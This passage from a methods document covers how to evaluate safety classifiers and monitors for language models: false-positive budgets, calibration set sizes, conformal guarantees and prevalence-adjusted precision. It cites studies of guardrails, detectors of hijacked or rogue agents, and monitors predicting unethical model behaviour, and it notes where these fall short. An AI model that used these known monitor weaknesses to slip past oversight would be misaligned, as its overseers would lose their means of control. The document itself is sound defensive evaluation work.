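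A block of tied scores can cause a collapse like this. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 harmless prompts in the running example scored exactly 1, along with 1,500 of the 2,000 harmful ones. A budget of 150 false positives would give 75% recall. With a budget of 100, the threshold would have to exclude the whole block, so the classifier would flag nothing and recall would be zero. The reasoning guard came close to this on replies to XSTest prompts, where its recall was 97.4% at the default threshold, with a 17.9% false-positive rate, but only 2.6% at a 5% budget and zero at 1%.

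Extreme scores don't lower recall by themselves. If reasoning pushed every score toward 0 or 1 but kept the items in the same order, the evaluator could still find an equally good threshold, given enough decimal places. Part of the problem is rounding, which turns small differences into ties. Saving the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), helps prevent these ties, since probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 become 9.2 and 11.5.

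The larger problem is that reasoning also changes how the guard ranks items. Chegini and colleagues tracked the guard's probability of "unsafe" as it reasoned, and for one harmless prompt it rose from 9% to 99%. The average probability across many false positives also rose steadily toward 100%. These items end up with the same scores as the most obviously harmful ones, so no threshold can separate them, however finely it is adjusted.

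The researchers tried averaging the scores obtained with and without reasoning. This worked well for detecting made-up answers, their other task, but less reliably for safety. With Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, recall at a 1% false-positive budget was 24.1% with reasoning, 33.0% with averaging and 36.1% without reasoning. Turning reasoning off seems the better default when the false-positive budget is tight.

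Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same pattern in a guard that screens text and images. 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive budget. Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, scores in one pass without reasoning. Its scores are spread more evenly, which makes the threshold easier to adjust, but the case would be stronger if Na had compared the two guards' recall at a 1% budget. Evenly spread scores can also come with many false alarms. When ResponseGuard checked replies sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies and 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose that setting to stop harmful replies early and doesn't present it as a strict operating point.

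A classifier that returns only a verdict has a single operating point. If its false-positive rate is within the budget, the evaluator can report recall at that rate. If the rate exceeds the budget, the classifier fails and the evaluator has no recall to report.

There are two simple ways to get a score from such a classifier, and neither works very well. One is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with its reasoning turned off. Average recall at 1% was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities, and on five of the nine test sets recall with stated confidence was zero. The two scores ranked items similarly (their rank correlation was 0.86), so recall was probably lower because the model used only a few confidence values. The other way is to run the guard several times and count its "unsafe"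 verdicts. Na reran a reasoning guard five times on each item, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Most items would therefore get either all "unsafe" verdicts or none, so this score would also be saturated.

### One threshold or one per dataset

A deployed classifier must apply the same threshold to every message, because messages arrive without a label showing which benchmark they resemble. Many papers instead set a separate threshold for each test set, which can make a classifier look much better than it could be in use.

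Suppose a classifier is run on two small test sets. In the first, all the harmless items score below 0.3 and all the harmful ones between 0.4 and 0.6. In the second, the harmless items score up to 0.7 and the harmful ones above 0.8. A threshold of 0.3 for the first set and 0.7 for the second would catch every harmful item with no false positives. But if both sets had to share a threshold, 0.3 would flag many harmless items in the second set, and 0.7 would miss every harmful item in the first.

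Separate thresholds can also make recall look too low, because applying the budget to hard benign text alone requires a very strict threshold. This may partly explain the zero recall on XSTest.

Readers often have to infer which method a paper used. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for financial, medical and legal text and reports 86.2% recall on prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. That figure is the unweighted average of the results for the three fields (86.5%, 83.7% and 88.5%), which suggests a separate threshold for each. The results on public benchmarks are clearer evidence, because they leave out the HarmBench prompts on the grounds that the set has no harmless prompts from which to calculate a false-positive rate. With a common threshold, the paper could have reported recall on HarmBench without harmless prompts from that set.

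The same results show how far apart the thresholds can be. WildGuard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 91.0% on XSTest and 4.6% on the Aegis 2.0 benchmark. At its default threshold, WildGuard flags 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 41.2% of those in Aegis 2.0, so reaching 1% takes almost no adjustment on XSTest and a very large one on Aegis 2.0. A deployer can't learn from either recall figure how much WildGuard would catch with one threshold for both benchmarks.

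| Source | Harmless items that set the threshold | Thresholds per classifier at a given budget |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* | 10,000 WildChat prompts | One |
| Jacob and colleagues | The whole test pool | One |
| Chegini and colleagues | Apparently each test set's own | Apparently one per test set |
| Choi and colleagues | Apparently each benchmark's or field's own | Apparently one per benchmark or field |
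| Na | Not stated | Not stated |

The evidence for Chegini and colleagues is that they report recall at a 1% false-positive rate for each test set and then average the results, weighted by set size. Their main comparison probably still holds, because they evaluated both versions of the guard in the same way and the gap is large. However, a deployer should not expect the 40.0% recall.

The results of Choi and colleagues are still useful for comparing guards. At their default thresholds, ExpGuard has an F1 of 92.7 on chatbot replies and WildGuard has 77.4, but ExpGuard flags 6.8% of harmless replies and WildGuard only 1.1%. When both are held to a 1% false-positive rate, they have the same average recall on replies, 64.2%. On prompts, ExpGuard stays well ahead, with a recall of 86.2% to WildGuard's 67.0%.

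The design in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* is the best of these to copy. It uses one threshold per guard for harmful requests from all three benchmarks. The findings held when the thresholds came from a second collection of real conversations.

A single threshold fixes only the pooled false-positive rate, and the rates for different kinds of text can still differ. Jacob and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless text from applications. At that threshold, the detector flagged 1.61% of ordinary chatbot questions and 1.27% of the two kinds of text combined. A service that knows the kind of text before classifying it can use separate thresholds, such as one for users' prompts and another for the chatbot's replies, each with its own share of the false-positive budget.

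### Recall for each kind of harm

Overall recall depends on which harms the tester collected, so a report should also break it down by category at the common threshold. Suppose the 2,000 harmful prompts in the running example cover three kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Prompts | Recall at default threshold | Recall at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 800 | 95% | 85% |
| Fraud | 700 | 90% | 70% |
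| Self-harm | 500 | 82% | 46% |
| All | 2,000 | 90% | 70% |

The stricter threshold lowers recall by 10 points on violence and 36 on self-harm. A deployer who saw only the overall drop of 20 points wouldn't know that the classifier now misses more than half of the self-harm prompts. If self-harm made up half of the harmful prompts on the real service, with violence and fraud a quarter each, overall recall would be about 62% instead of 70%.

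Recall can be compared across categories only if they share a threshold. ExpGuard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 83.3% on financial replies and 42.7% on medical ones, but if each field had its own threshold, these figures don't show how recall would differ between the two fields in deployment.

### Dividing one budget among categories

Some classifiers return a separate score for each kind of harm, as OpenAI's moderation service does, and flag an item if any score exceeds the threshold for its category. If every category had a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate would exceed the 1% budget unless they all flagged the same harmless items. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, two guards that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts together flagged 1.8%.

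An equal split of the budget is simple but usually wasteful. Suppose that lowering the fraud threshold slightly would catch four more harmful prompts for each extra false alarm, and lowering the violence threshold would catch two. Moving one false alarm from violence to fraud would then catch about two more harmful prompts at no cost. The best division is the one where no such move helps, which means that the last false alarm spent on each category gains the same amount. If some harms matter more than others, the deployer multiplies each gain by a weight v:

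v₁ × ΔTP₁ / ΔFP₁ = v₂ × ΔTP₂ / ΔFP₂ = …

Lowering a category's threshold slightly catches ΔTP more harmful items and causes ΔFP more false alarms.

In practice, the deployer can start with very strict thresholds and keep lowering whichever one gains most per false alarm, until the budget runs out. Take a second invented classifier with three scores, tested on the same prompts with the same budget of 100 false positives. The table gives the extra harmful prompts it catches for each block of 25 false alarms:

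| False alarms spent on the category | Violence | Fraud | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 | 600 | 450 | 200 |
| Second 25 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Third 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The first blocks for all the categories together use 75 false alarms. The last 25 go to fraud, where they let the classifier catch 100 more prompts, for a total of 1,350. If the deployer counts a missed self-harm prompt as twice as bad as any other, the 80 prompts in the second self-harm block count as 160, so the last 25 false alarms go to self-harm instead. The classifier then catches 80 more self-harm prompts but 20 fewer prompts overall, for a total of 1,330.

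This method assumes that gains shrink as a category gets more of the budget. If a later block gains more than an earlier one, the deployer should compare whole combinations of thresholds. Each step should also count only new flags, since two categories may flag the same prompt. Because this method uses harmful items to choose the thresholds, the final recall must be measured on different harmful items. A single threshold avoids this problem because it is chosen using only harmless items.

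*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* is the closest real test of a shared budget, although it combines whole guards instead of categories. It measures how many of 344 harmful requests got past the guards, all of which the protected chatbot would answer if they were worded softly. The best single guard missed 153 at a 1% false-positive rate. The best pair, with each guard set to 1%, missed 108, but its combined false-positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate the best single guard missed only 116. When the pairs had to share a 1% budget, none of the 21 did better than the best single guard, and all seven guards together missed 184. The two guards in most pairs tended to miss the same requests, so the second used part of the budget but caught few additional harmful requests.

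## How many harmless examples the budget needs

A threshold that flags 1% of one sample of harmless text will flag a somewhat different share of new harmless text, even if the traffic hasn't changed. If the calibration set (the harmless sample used to set the threshold) contains unusually few high-scoring items, the threshold will be too low and the classifier will raise more false alarms than planned. The likely size of this error depends mainly on how many harmless examples the deployer has.

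### How far off the rate can be

The exact binomial interval gives the true false-positive rates that are compatible with an observed count. At 95% confidence:

| False positives | Harmless items | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Strictly, these intervals apply to a threshold chosen beforehand and tested on new items. Setting the threshold on the same items leaves the upper limit unchanged and raises the lower limit slightly.

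The relative error depends on the number of false positives. With 100 false positives it is about 20%, whether they come from 10,000 harmless examples at a 1% budget or 100,000 at a 0.1% budget. A budget ten times stricter therefore needs about ten times as many harmless examples to keep the same relative error.

The same applies to each kind of text that has its own limit. In the running example, the stricter threshold flags 70 of the 1,000 hard prompts, so the true rate on such prompts could be from about 5.5% to 8.8%. The estimated rate of 0.4% in the service's own traffic depends mostly on 30 flagged ordinary prompts, and its interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

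A small calibration set also limits which budgets are possible, because with n harmless items the observed false-positive rate can only be a multiple of 1/n. With 1,000 items, a budget of 0.05% allows no false positives. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a screening tool for genome-editing plans, reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1.105%, the nearest attainable rate to 1%. That matches 4 false positives among its 362 harmless test sequences. Three would have given 0.83%, which is the better choice if 1% is a limit rather than a target.

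Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, measured this error directly for a detector of watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as AI-generated. They set the detector's threshold on 200 unwatermarked texts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and tested it on another 800. Over 20 random splits of the same 1,000 texts, the actual rate ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a mean of 4.84% and a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. Chance alone predicts a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for samples of this size, which is enough to explain the spread. Recall averaged 77.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

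### A guarantee for the threshold in hand

A deployer who needs to be confident of staying within the budget can allow fewer false positives in the calibration set than the budget permits. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, worked out how many fewer. Their "umbrella algorithm" works with any classifier that returns a score, however the scores are distributed.

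Let α be the budget and q the score that exactly a share α of all harmless text exceeds. A threshold breaks the budget only if it is below q. If the deployer allows k false positives among n calibration items, the threshold is the score in position k + 1 from the top. For that score to be below q, at most k of the n items can have scores above q. Each item has a probability α of scoring above q, so the chance of breaking the budget is a binomial probability:

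P(true rate > α) = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The deployer picks the largest k for which this sum is at most δ, the accepted chance of failure. Tied scores can only lower the true chance of failure.

The strictest usable threshold is the highest calibration score, where k = 0 and the sum is (1 − α)ⁿ. The calibration set therefore needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) items. For 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1%, it needs 299 harmless examples, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. (This is probably why *SwarmReconGuard* calibrated on 299 harmless streams.) The minimum for 1% drops to 230 at 90% confidence, which is the default in a version of the algorithm that *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses for data in multi-dimensional arrays.

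These minimums are enough for a guarantee but not for good recall, because a threshold at the highest calibration score is usually much stricter than it needs to be. For a 1% budget at 95% confidence:

| Calibration items | False positives allowed | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |

With 299 examples, the deployer uses only a third of the budget on average, so recall is lower than the full budget would allow. With the 10,000 prompts of the running example, the threshold moves from the 101st highest score to the 84th. Suppose that this lowers recall from 70% to 67%. The deployer loses those three points in order to be 95% confident of staying within the budget, and would lose less with more harmless examples. The example service doesn't need this stricter threshold, because its plain threshold flags well under 1% of the harmless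 prompts in its own traffic.

Other guarantees can require far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for its safety detector that adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the target false-positive rate. With 10,000 harmless examples and 95% confidence, it adds almost 1.4 percentage points, so a 1% target guarantees only a rate of about 2.4% or less. Guaranteeing 1% this way would take more than 18,000 examples, even with no false positives in calibration. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold and allows the same error at each, whereas a deployer with one budget needs only one threshold.

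### A guarantee on average

Conformal calibration offers a weaker guarantee that costs less recall. It gives each new item x a p-value based on how its score s(x) ranks among the calibration scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The classifier flags the item if p(x) is at most α. If the new item is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration items, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α.

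The conformal procedure sets the threshold about one place higher in the ranked scores than the basic procedure does. With 10,000 calibration items and a 1% budget, the threshold is the 100th highest score instead of the 101st, which makes almost no difference. The difference is larger in a small set. With 100 items, the basic threshold is the second-highest score, where the true false-positive rate averages about 2%, while the conformal threshold is the highest score, where it averages just under 1%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% budget needs at least 99 calibration items.

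The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a deployer usually has only one. With 10,000 items, the true false-positive rate of a conformal threshold is above 1% almost half the time, though rarely by much. When Tong and colleagues set an ordinary threshold on each of 1,000 simulated data sets to meet a 5% limit, only about half of the thresholds had true rates below 5%.

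In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that a guarantee that holds on average across calibration sets may be of little use to someone who will screen many items with only one. They call a true false-positive rate above 1.5% "quite possible" even with 1,600 calibration items and a 1% target, and their formula gives a probability of about 3%. They also provide a correction that holds with high probability at all p-value cut-offs at once, which would suit a service with several budgets. With 1,000 calibration items and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the classifier flags fewer items.

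Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, calls the two kinds of guarantee "control-in-expectation" and "control-in-probability". Control-in-expectation is probably enough for most services with thousands of harmless examples, since reviewers can cope with a rate of 1.1%. If the budget is a promise to customers or a regulator, the umbrella algorithm is the better choice.

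### What happened with email classifiers

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on three classifiers that detect phishing and spam. They set the ordinary thresholds on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and the conformal thresholds on a separate set of 2,000, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate in both cases. These are the results on a test set with 3,911 legitimate emails:

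| Classifier | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary | False positives, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older general-purpose model, for a probability of phishing. The conformal threshold cut its false positives by four-fifths and its recall by 6.3 points. GPT-4o, another older model, lost so much recall that they would reject it at this budget. That loss was due less to the conformal method than to GPT-4o's scores, which allowed no threshold between one that flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and one that flagged 1.5%. Averaging three runs per email gave 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%,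 but tripled the number of model calls.

The Claude result probably makes conformal calibration look better than it is. A threshold with a true rate of 4% should flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, but a 1% limit allows only 17. Chance can't explain that gap. Either the validation emails differed from the test emails or, more likely, the rule for ordinary thresholds flagged a whole block of emails with tied scores. In that case, flagging only scores strictly above the threshold, as in the basic procedure, would have prevented most of the excess. The BERT result seems a better guide to what conformal calibration itself adds, because ties hardly matter there, and it showed only a small difference.

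Bista and colleagues also repeated the BERT calibration with smaller sets. The standard deviation of the false-positive rate was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 with 1,000, and they recommend at least 1,000. That minimum seems low for a 1% budget if the deployer cares about its own threshold and not just the average. With 1,000 examples, the true rate of a conformal threshold can easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

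### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that new harmless text resembles the calibration text. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, above the intended maximum of 1%. A larger calibration set doesn't fix this.

If the deployer knows how the new traffic differs, it can give more weight to the calibration items that resemble that traffic. But Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that weighting can't correct for kinds of text that are missing from the calibration set, and that estimated weights no longer give an exact guarantee.

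The calibration items must also be new to the classifier. Huang shows that choosing a simple classifier and its threshold on the same data misses the target even on average, because the choice favors whatever happened to work well on those items.

The guarantees also assume that the calibration items are independent, which they often aren't. Ali and colleagues ran their tool on 288 legitimate plans, and it refused none. If the plans were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong refusals would be 1.03%. But all 288 came from three templates, and treating each template as a single item raises the bound to 63.2%. The true uncertainty is probably in between.

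Prompts from the same user or conversation cause a milder version of this problem. A common approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between false alarms within a group. If the 10,000 harmless prompts in the running example came from 1,000 users with ten prompts each, and ρ were 0.3, they would count as only about 2,700 independent prompts. The interval around a 1% rate would then be about 0.7% to 1.5% instead of 0.8% to 1.2%. Collecting one prompt from each of 10,000 users would avoid the problem.

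### Uncertainty in recall

Recall has its own sampling error, which depends on the number of harmful items. In the running example, catching 1,400 of 2,000 harmful prompts gives an interval of about 68% to 72%. Recall of 46% on the 500 self-harm prompts gives an interval of about 42% to 50%. Intervals are much wider for small categories. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, calculates that an observed recall of 90% has an interval of 74% to 98% with 30 examples and 55% to 99.8% with ten.

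These intervals apply to one fixed threshold. Recall "at a 1% false-positive rate" is more uncertain, because a different calibration set would have given a different threshold. To include both sources of error, an evaluator can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new harmless set of the same size at random from the original one, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
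2. Do the same with the harmful set.
3. Set the threshold again on the new harmless set, and measure recall on the new harmful set.
4. Repeat this at least 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recall figures.

If the items come in groups, such as users, conversations or templates, the evaluator should draw whole groups instead of single items. When comparing classifiers, the evaluator should use the same items for all of them in each draw, as in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text.

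In the running example, moving the threshold enough to add or remove 17 false positives changes recall by about three points. Including the uncertainty in the threshold would therefore widen the interval from about 68–72% to roughly 66–74%. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in their paper on the *pROC* software package, use a small medical study to show how much the interval can depend on whether the threshold or the false-positive rate is fixed. The interval for recall was 26.0% to 54.0% at one fixed threshold and 32.8% to 68.8% at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. They recommend that anyone who reports recall at a fixed threshold also report the uncertainty in the false-positive rate there.

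The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the budget allows only a few false positives, because the threshold then depends on a handful of top scores. No resample can contain a score higher than the original maximum. *LaRA* (2026), which tests methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given example, had only 30 negative examples, so a 5% budget allowed one false positive. The paper reports bootstrap intervals but cautions against interpreting small differences in recall at that budget.

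## Re-weighting precision to realistic prevalence

At its default threshold, the invented classifier has a precision of 81.8% on a test set where one prompt in six is harmful. A deployer can calculate the classifier's precision on real traffic from the recall, the false-positive rate and an estimate of the prevalence.

### The formula and its odds form

Let p be the prevalence, TPR the recall (the true-positive rate) and FPR the pooled false-positive rate. Of N prompts, pN are harmful, and the classifier flags pN × TPR of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − p)N × FPR of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

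precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose that 0.5% of the service's prompts are harmful, half the share it assumed when it set its budget. Of 100,000 prompts, 500 are harmful. At the default threshold, the classifier flags 450 of them and 3,980 (4%) of the 99,500 harmless prompts, so its precision is 10.2%. At the threshold set for a 1% budget, it flags 350 harmful prompts and 995 harmless ones, so its precision is 26.0%.

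Prevalence and error rates must use the same unit. If the false-positive rate is a share of conversations, prevalence must be the share of conversations that are harmful, which may be quite different from the share of messages that are harmful.

The same relationship is simpler in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

The left side is the number of correct flags per false flag. The right side multiplies the odds that a random prompt is harmful by TPR/FPR, which medical statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a harmful prompt than a harmless one. At the default threshold it is 22.5 (90% over 4%). The odds that a random prompt is harmful are 1 to 199, so the classifier produces about one correct flag for every nine false ones.

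This form makes it easy to see when a detector adds almost nothing. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of rogue behavior in coding agents on 216 runs, half of them rogue. One detector, a set of 847 hand-written patterns, caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 1.1. If 8.1% of runs were rogue, as in the paper's larger test set, which was designed to be more realistic, the detector's precision would be 8.9%, barely above the 8.1% expected from flagging runs at random.

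A deployer can also use the odds form when a publisher gives precision and class counts but no false-positive rate. The invented classifier has 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones on the test set, so the odds that a flag is correct are 4.5 to 1. The odds that a prompt in that set is harmful are 1 to 5, or 0.2. Dividing 4.5 by 0.2 gives 22.5, the same likelihood ratio as before.

Solving for the false-positive rate gives the highest rate that still allows a desired precision q:

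FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q

With 70% recall and 0.5% prevalence, the false-positive rate must be at most 0.35% for half of the flags to be correct, and at most 0.04% for 90% to be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behavior by language models, sets a target of at least 75% recall and 70% precision at 8% prevalence. At 75% recall, that target allows a false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%. None of the models tested met both conditions, and a monitor that just met them would have only about 12% precision at 0.5% prevalence.

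### Rare harm and false alarms

People often judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the detected event is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out its consequences for programs that detect computer intrusions. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The prevalence of intrusion records is 2 in 100,000.

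With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

In the odds form, halving recall and doubling the false-positive rate each halve the odds. In practice, the false-positive rate matters more because it can vary by a factor of a thousand. A usable detector's recall is rarely below 50%, so improving it can at most double the odds.

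Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. He had no experiments from computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Content reviewers may be more tolerant, since rejecting flags is part of their job. Users whose requests are blocked automatically will probably be less tolerant.

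At the default threshold, the classifier leaves about 95,600 of the 100,000 prompts unflagged, and 99.95% of those are harmless. This does not make up for the unreliability of its flags, because 99.5% of all prompts are harmless and any classifier would therefore score high on this measure.

### Weighting the test rows

A deployer can get the same precision by weighting each test row by the number of real prompts it represents. If 500 of 100,000 real prompts are harmful, each of the 2,000 harmful test rows represents 0.25 real prompts, and each of the 10,000 harmless rows represents 9.95. The 1,800 correct flags then count as 450 and the 400 false ones as 3,980, as before.

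Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, use an equivalent method that leaves correct flags alone and multiplies only the false ones. With π as the harmful share of the test set and π₀ as the prevalence of interest, the multiplier is:

π × (1 − π₀) / (π₀ × (1 − π))

For the running example it is 39.8. The 400 false flags become 15,920, and 1,800 out of 17,720 is again 10.2%.

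Row weights are useful for measures that have no simple formula. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applied them to two image-safety test sets, one 38% unsafe and the other 43%, to see whether its findings would hold at 25%, 10% and 5%. The paper compared averaging a model's scores over several prompts with using the best single prompt. On one measure of how well the scores work as probabilities, averaging was clearly better in 13 of 14 comparisons at 10% unsafe and in 12 at 5%. On another, averaging was clearly better in 12 comparisons at the original class ratios and in 10 at 5%, where the single prompt was better in the other four.

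Some evaluators instead remove harmful items until the test set has a realistic class ratio. *SLM-Mod* (2024), for example, tests Reddit moderation models on balanced sets and on sets where moderators had removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the comments. Removing items gives a similar answer on average but wastes data. To reach 0.5% prevalence with 10,000 harmless prompts, the invented test could keep only about 50 of its 2,000 harmful ones. Siblini and colleagues compared the two methods on credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The average over 1,000 random removals was very close to the value from their formula, which needs no random draws.

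### The mix of harmless text

With several kinds of harmless text, the pooled false-positive rate in the formula is the weighted average for real traffic:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × Σ wₖ × FPRₖ)

Each harmful test row then has weight p divided by the number of harmful rows, and each harmless row of kind k has weight (1 − p) × wₖ divided by the number of rows of that kind. Multiplying by 100,000 gives counts. If hard prompts make up 1% of the service's harmless traffic, an ordinary test row represents 10.9 real prompts and a hard one represents 0.995. These are the results per 100,000 prompts at a prevalence of 0.5%:

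| Threshold | Hard share of harmless text | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10%, as in the test | 450 | 3,980 | 10.2% |
| Default | 1%, as in real traffic | 450 | 2,189 | 17.1% |
| Set for a 1% budget | 10%, as in the test | 350 | 995 | 26.0% |
| Set for a 1% budget | 1%, as in real traffic | 350 | 398 | 46.8% |

At the stricter threshold, a deployer who corrected for prevalence but kept the test's benign mix would expect about three false flags for every correct one, while the service would get about one. This lower estimate is also uncertain, because sampling error in the 0.4% false-positive rate alone puts the precision anywhere from about 41% to 54%.

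Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured both effects on detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. They found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples in earlier studies' test sets, and that no study varied that share. About half of the examples in their own main test set were attacks.

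One of their detectors is a logistic regression on which tools the agent used and how it behaved. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.879, which would usually be considered good. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. An analyst would receive about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, about 15 of them real.

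That precision depends heavily on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary ones and 38.7% of hard ones. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. The 0.076 applies to the test's own mix, which is 27% hard. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating the mix next to every precision figure, and the threefold range at one prevalence strongly supports doing so.

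### Precision from 0.01% to 10% prevalence

The next table gives the invented classifier's flags per 100,000 prompts at other prevalences. Hard prompts make up 1% of the harmless traffic throughout.

| Prevalence | Default: correct flags | Default: false flags | Default: precision | 1% budget: correct flags | 1% budget: false flags | 1% budget: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 2,200 | 0.4% | 7 | 400 | 1.7% |
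| 0.1% | 90 | 2,198 | 3.9% | 70 | 400 | 14.9% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 2,189 | 17.1% | 350 | 398 | 46.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 2,178 | 29.2% | 700 | 396 | 63.9% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 2,090 | 68.3% | 3,500 | 380 | 90.2% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,980 | 82.0% | 7,000 | 360 | 95.1% |

As prevalence rises, the number of correct flags rises in proportion, but the number of false flags hardly changes because nearly all prompts are harmless at every prevalence in the table. So when harm is very rare, a tenfold error in the estimated prevalence causes nearly a tenfold error in precision. At the stricter threshold, half the flags would be correct at a prevalence of about 0.57%.

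At fixed thresholds, the classifier with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher precision at any prevalence. *HALLMARK* makes this point about citation checkers. Their precision still changes with prevalence, and at a prevalence of 2% one of them, GPT-5.1, would have a precision of only 4.0%. Ranking by precision also favors classifiers that flag very little, so it makes sense only alongside recall.

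### Average precision at a stated prevalence

Average precision, or the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the class ratio of the test set, so figures from test sets with different ratios aren't comparable. Siblini and colleagues correct this by calculating precision at one reference prevalence, π₀, for every threshold:

calibrated average precision = Σ (TPRₖ − TPRₖ₋₁) × precision(threshold k, π₀)

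The thresholds run from strictest to loosest, so each step adds the share of harmful items newly caught, multiplied by the precision at that threshold.

Siblini and colleagues, who work at a payments company, were motivated by a fraud detector whose average precision fell over time while fraud was also becoming rarer. Ordinary average precision couldn't show whether the detector had become worse. In simulations, they lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1% without changing how well the scores separated the classes. Ordinary average precision fell sharply, while the calibrated version stayed nearly constant.

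The reference prevalence should be close to the real one. In four datasets with under 1% positive items, calibrating to 50% prevalence ranked models more like the area under the ROC curve than like ordinary average precision. A reference of 50% gives false alarms little weight, which defeats the purpose of using precision for rare harm.

Abbasi and colleagues used this measure for their detectors. The logistic regression's average precision was 0.523 at 10% prevalence, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, all computed from the same scores. An earlier version of their study removed attacks to reach each prevalence, and the interval at 2% in that version was about two and a half times as wide.

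### Whether the scores stay the same

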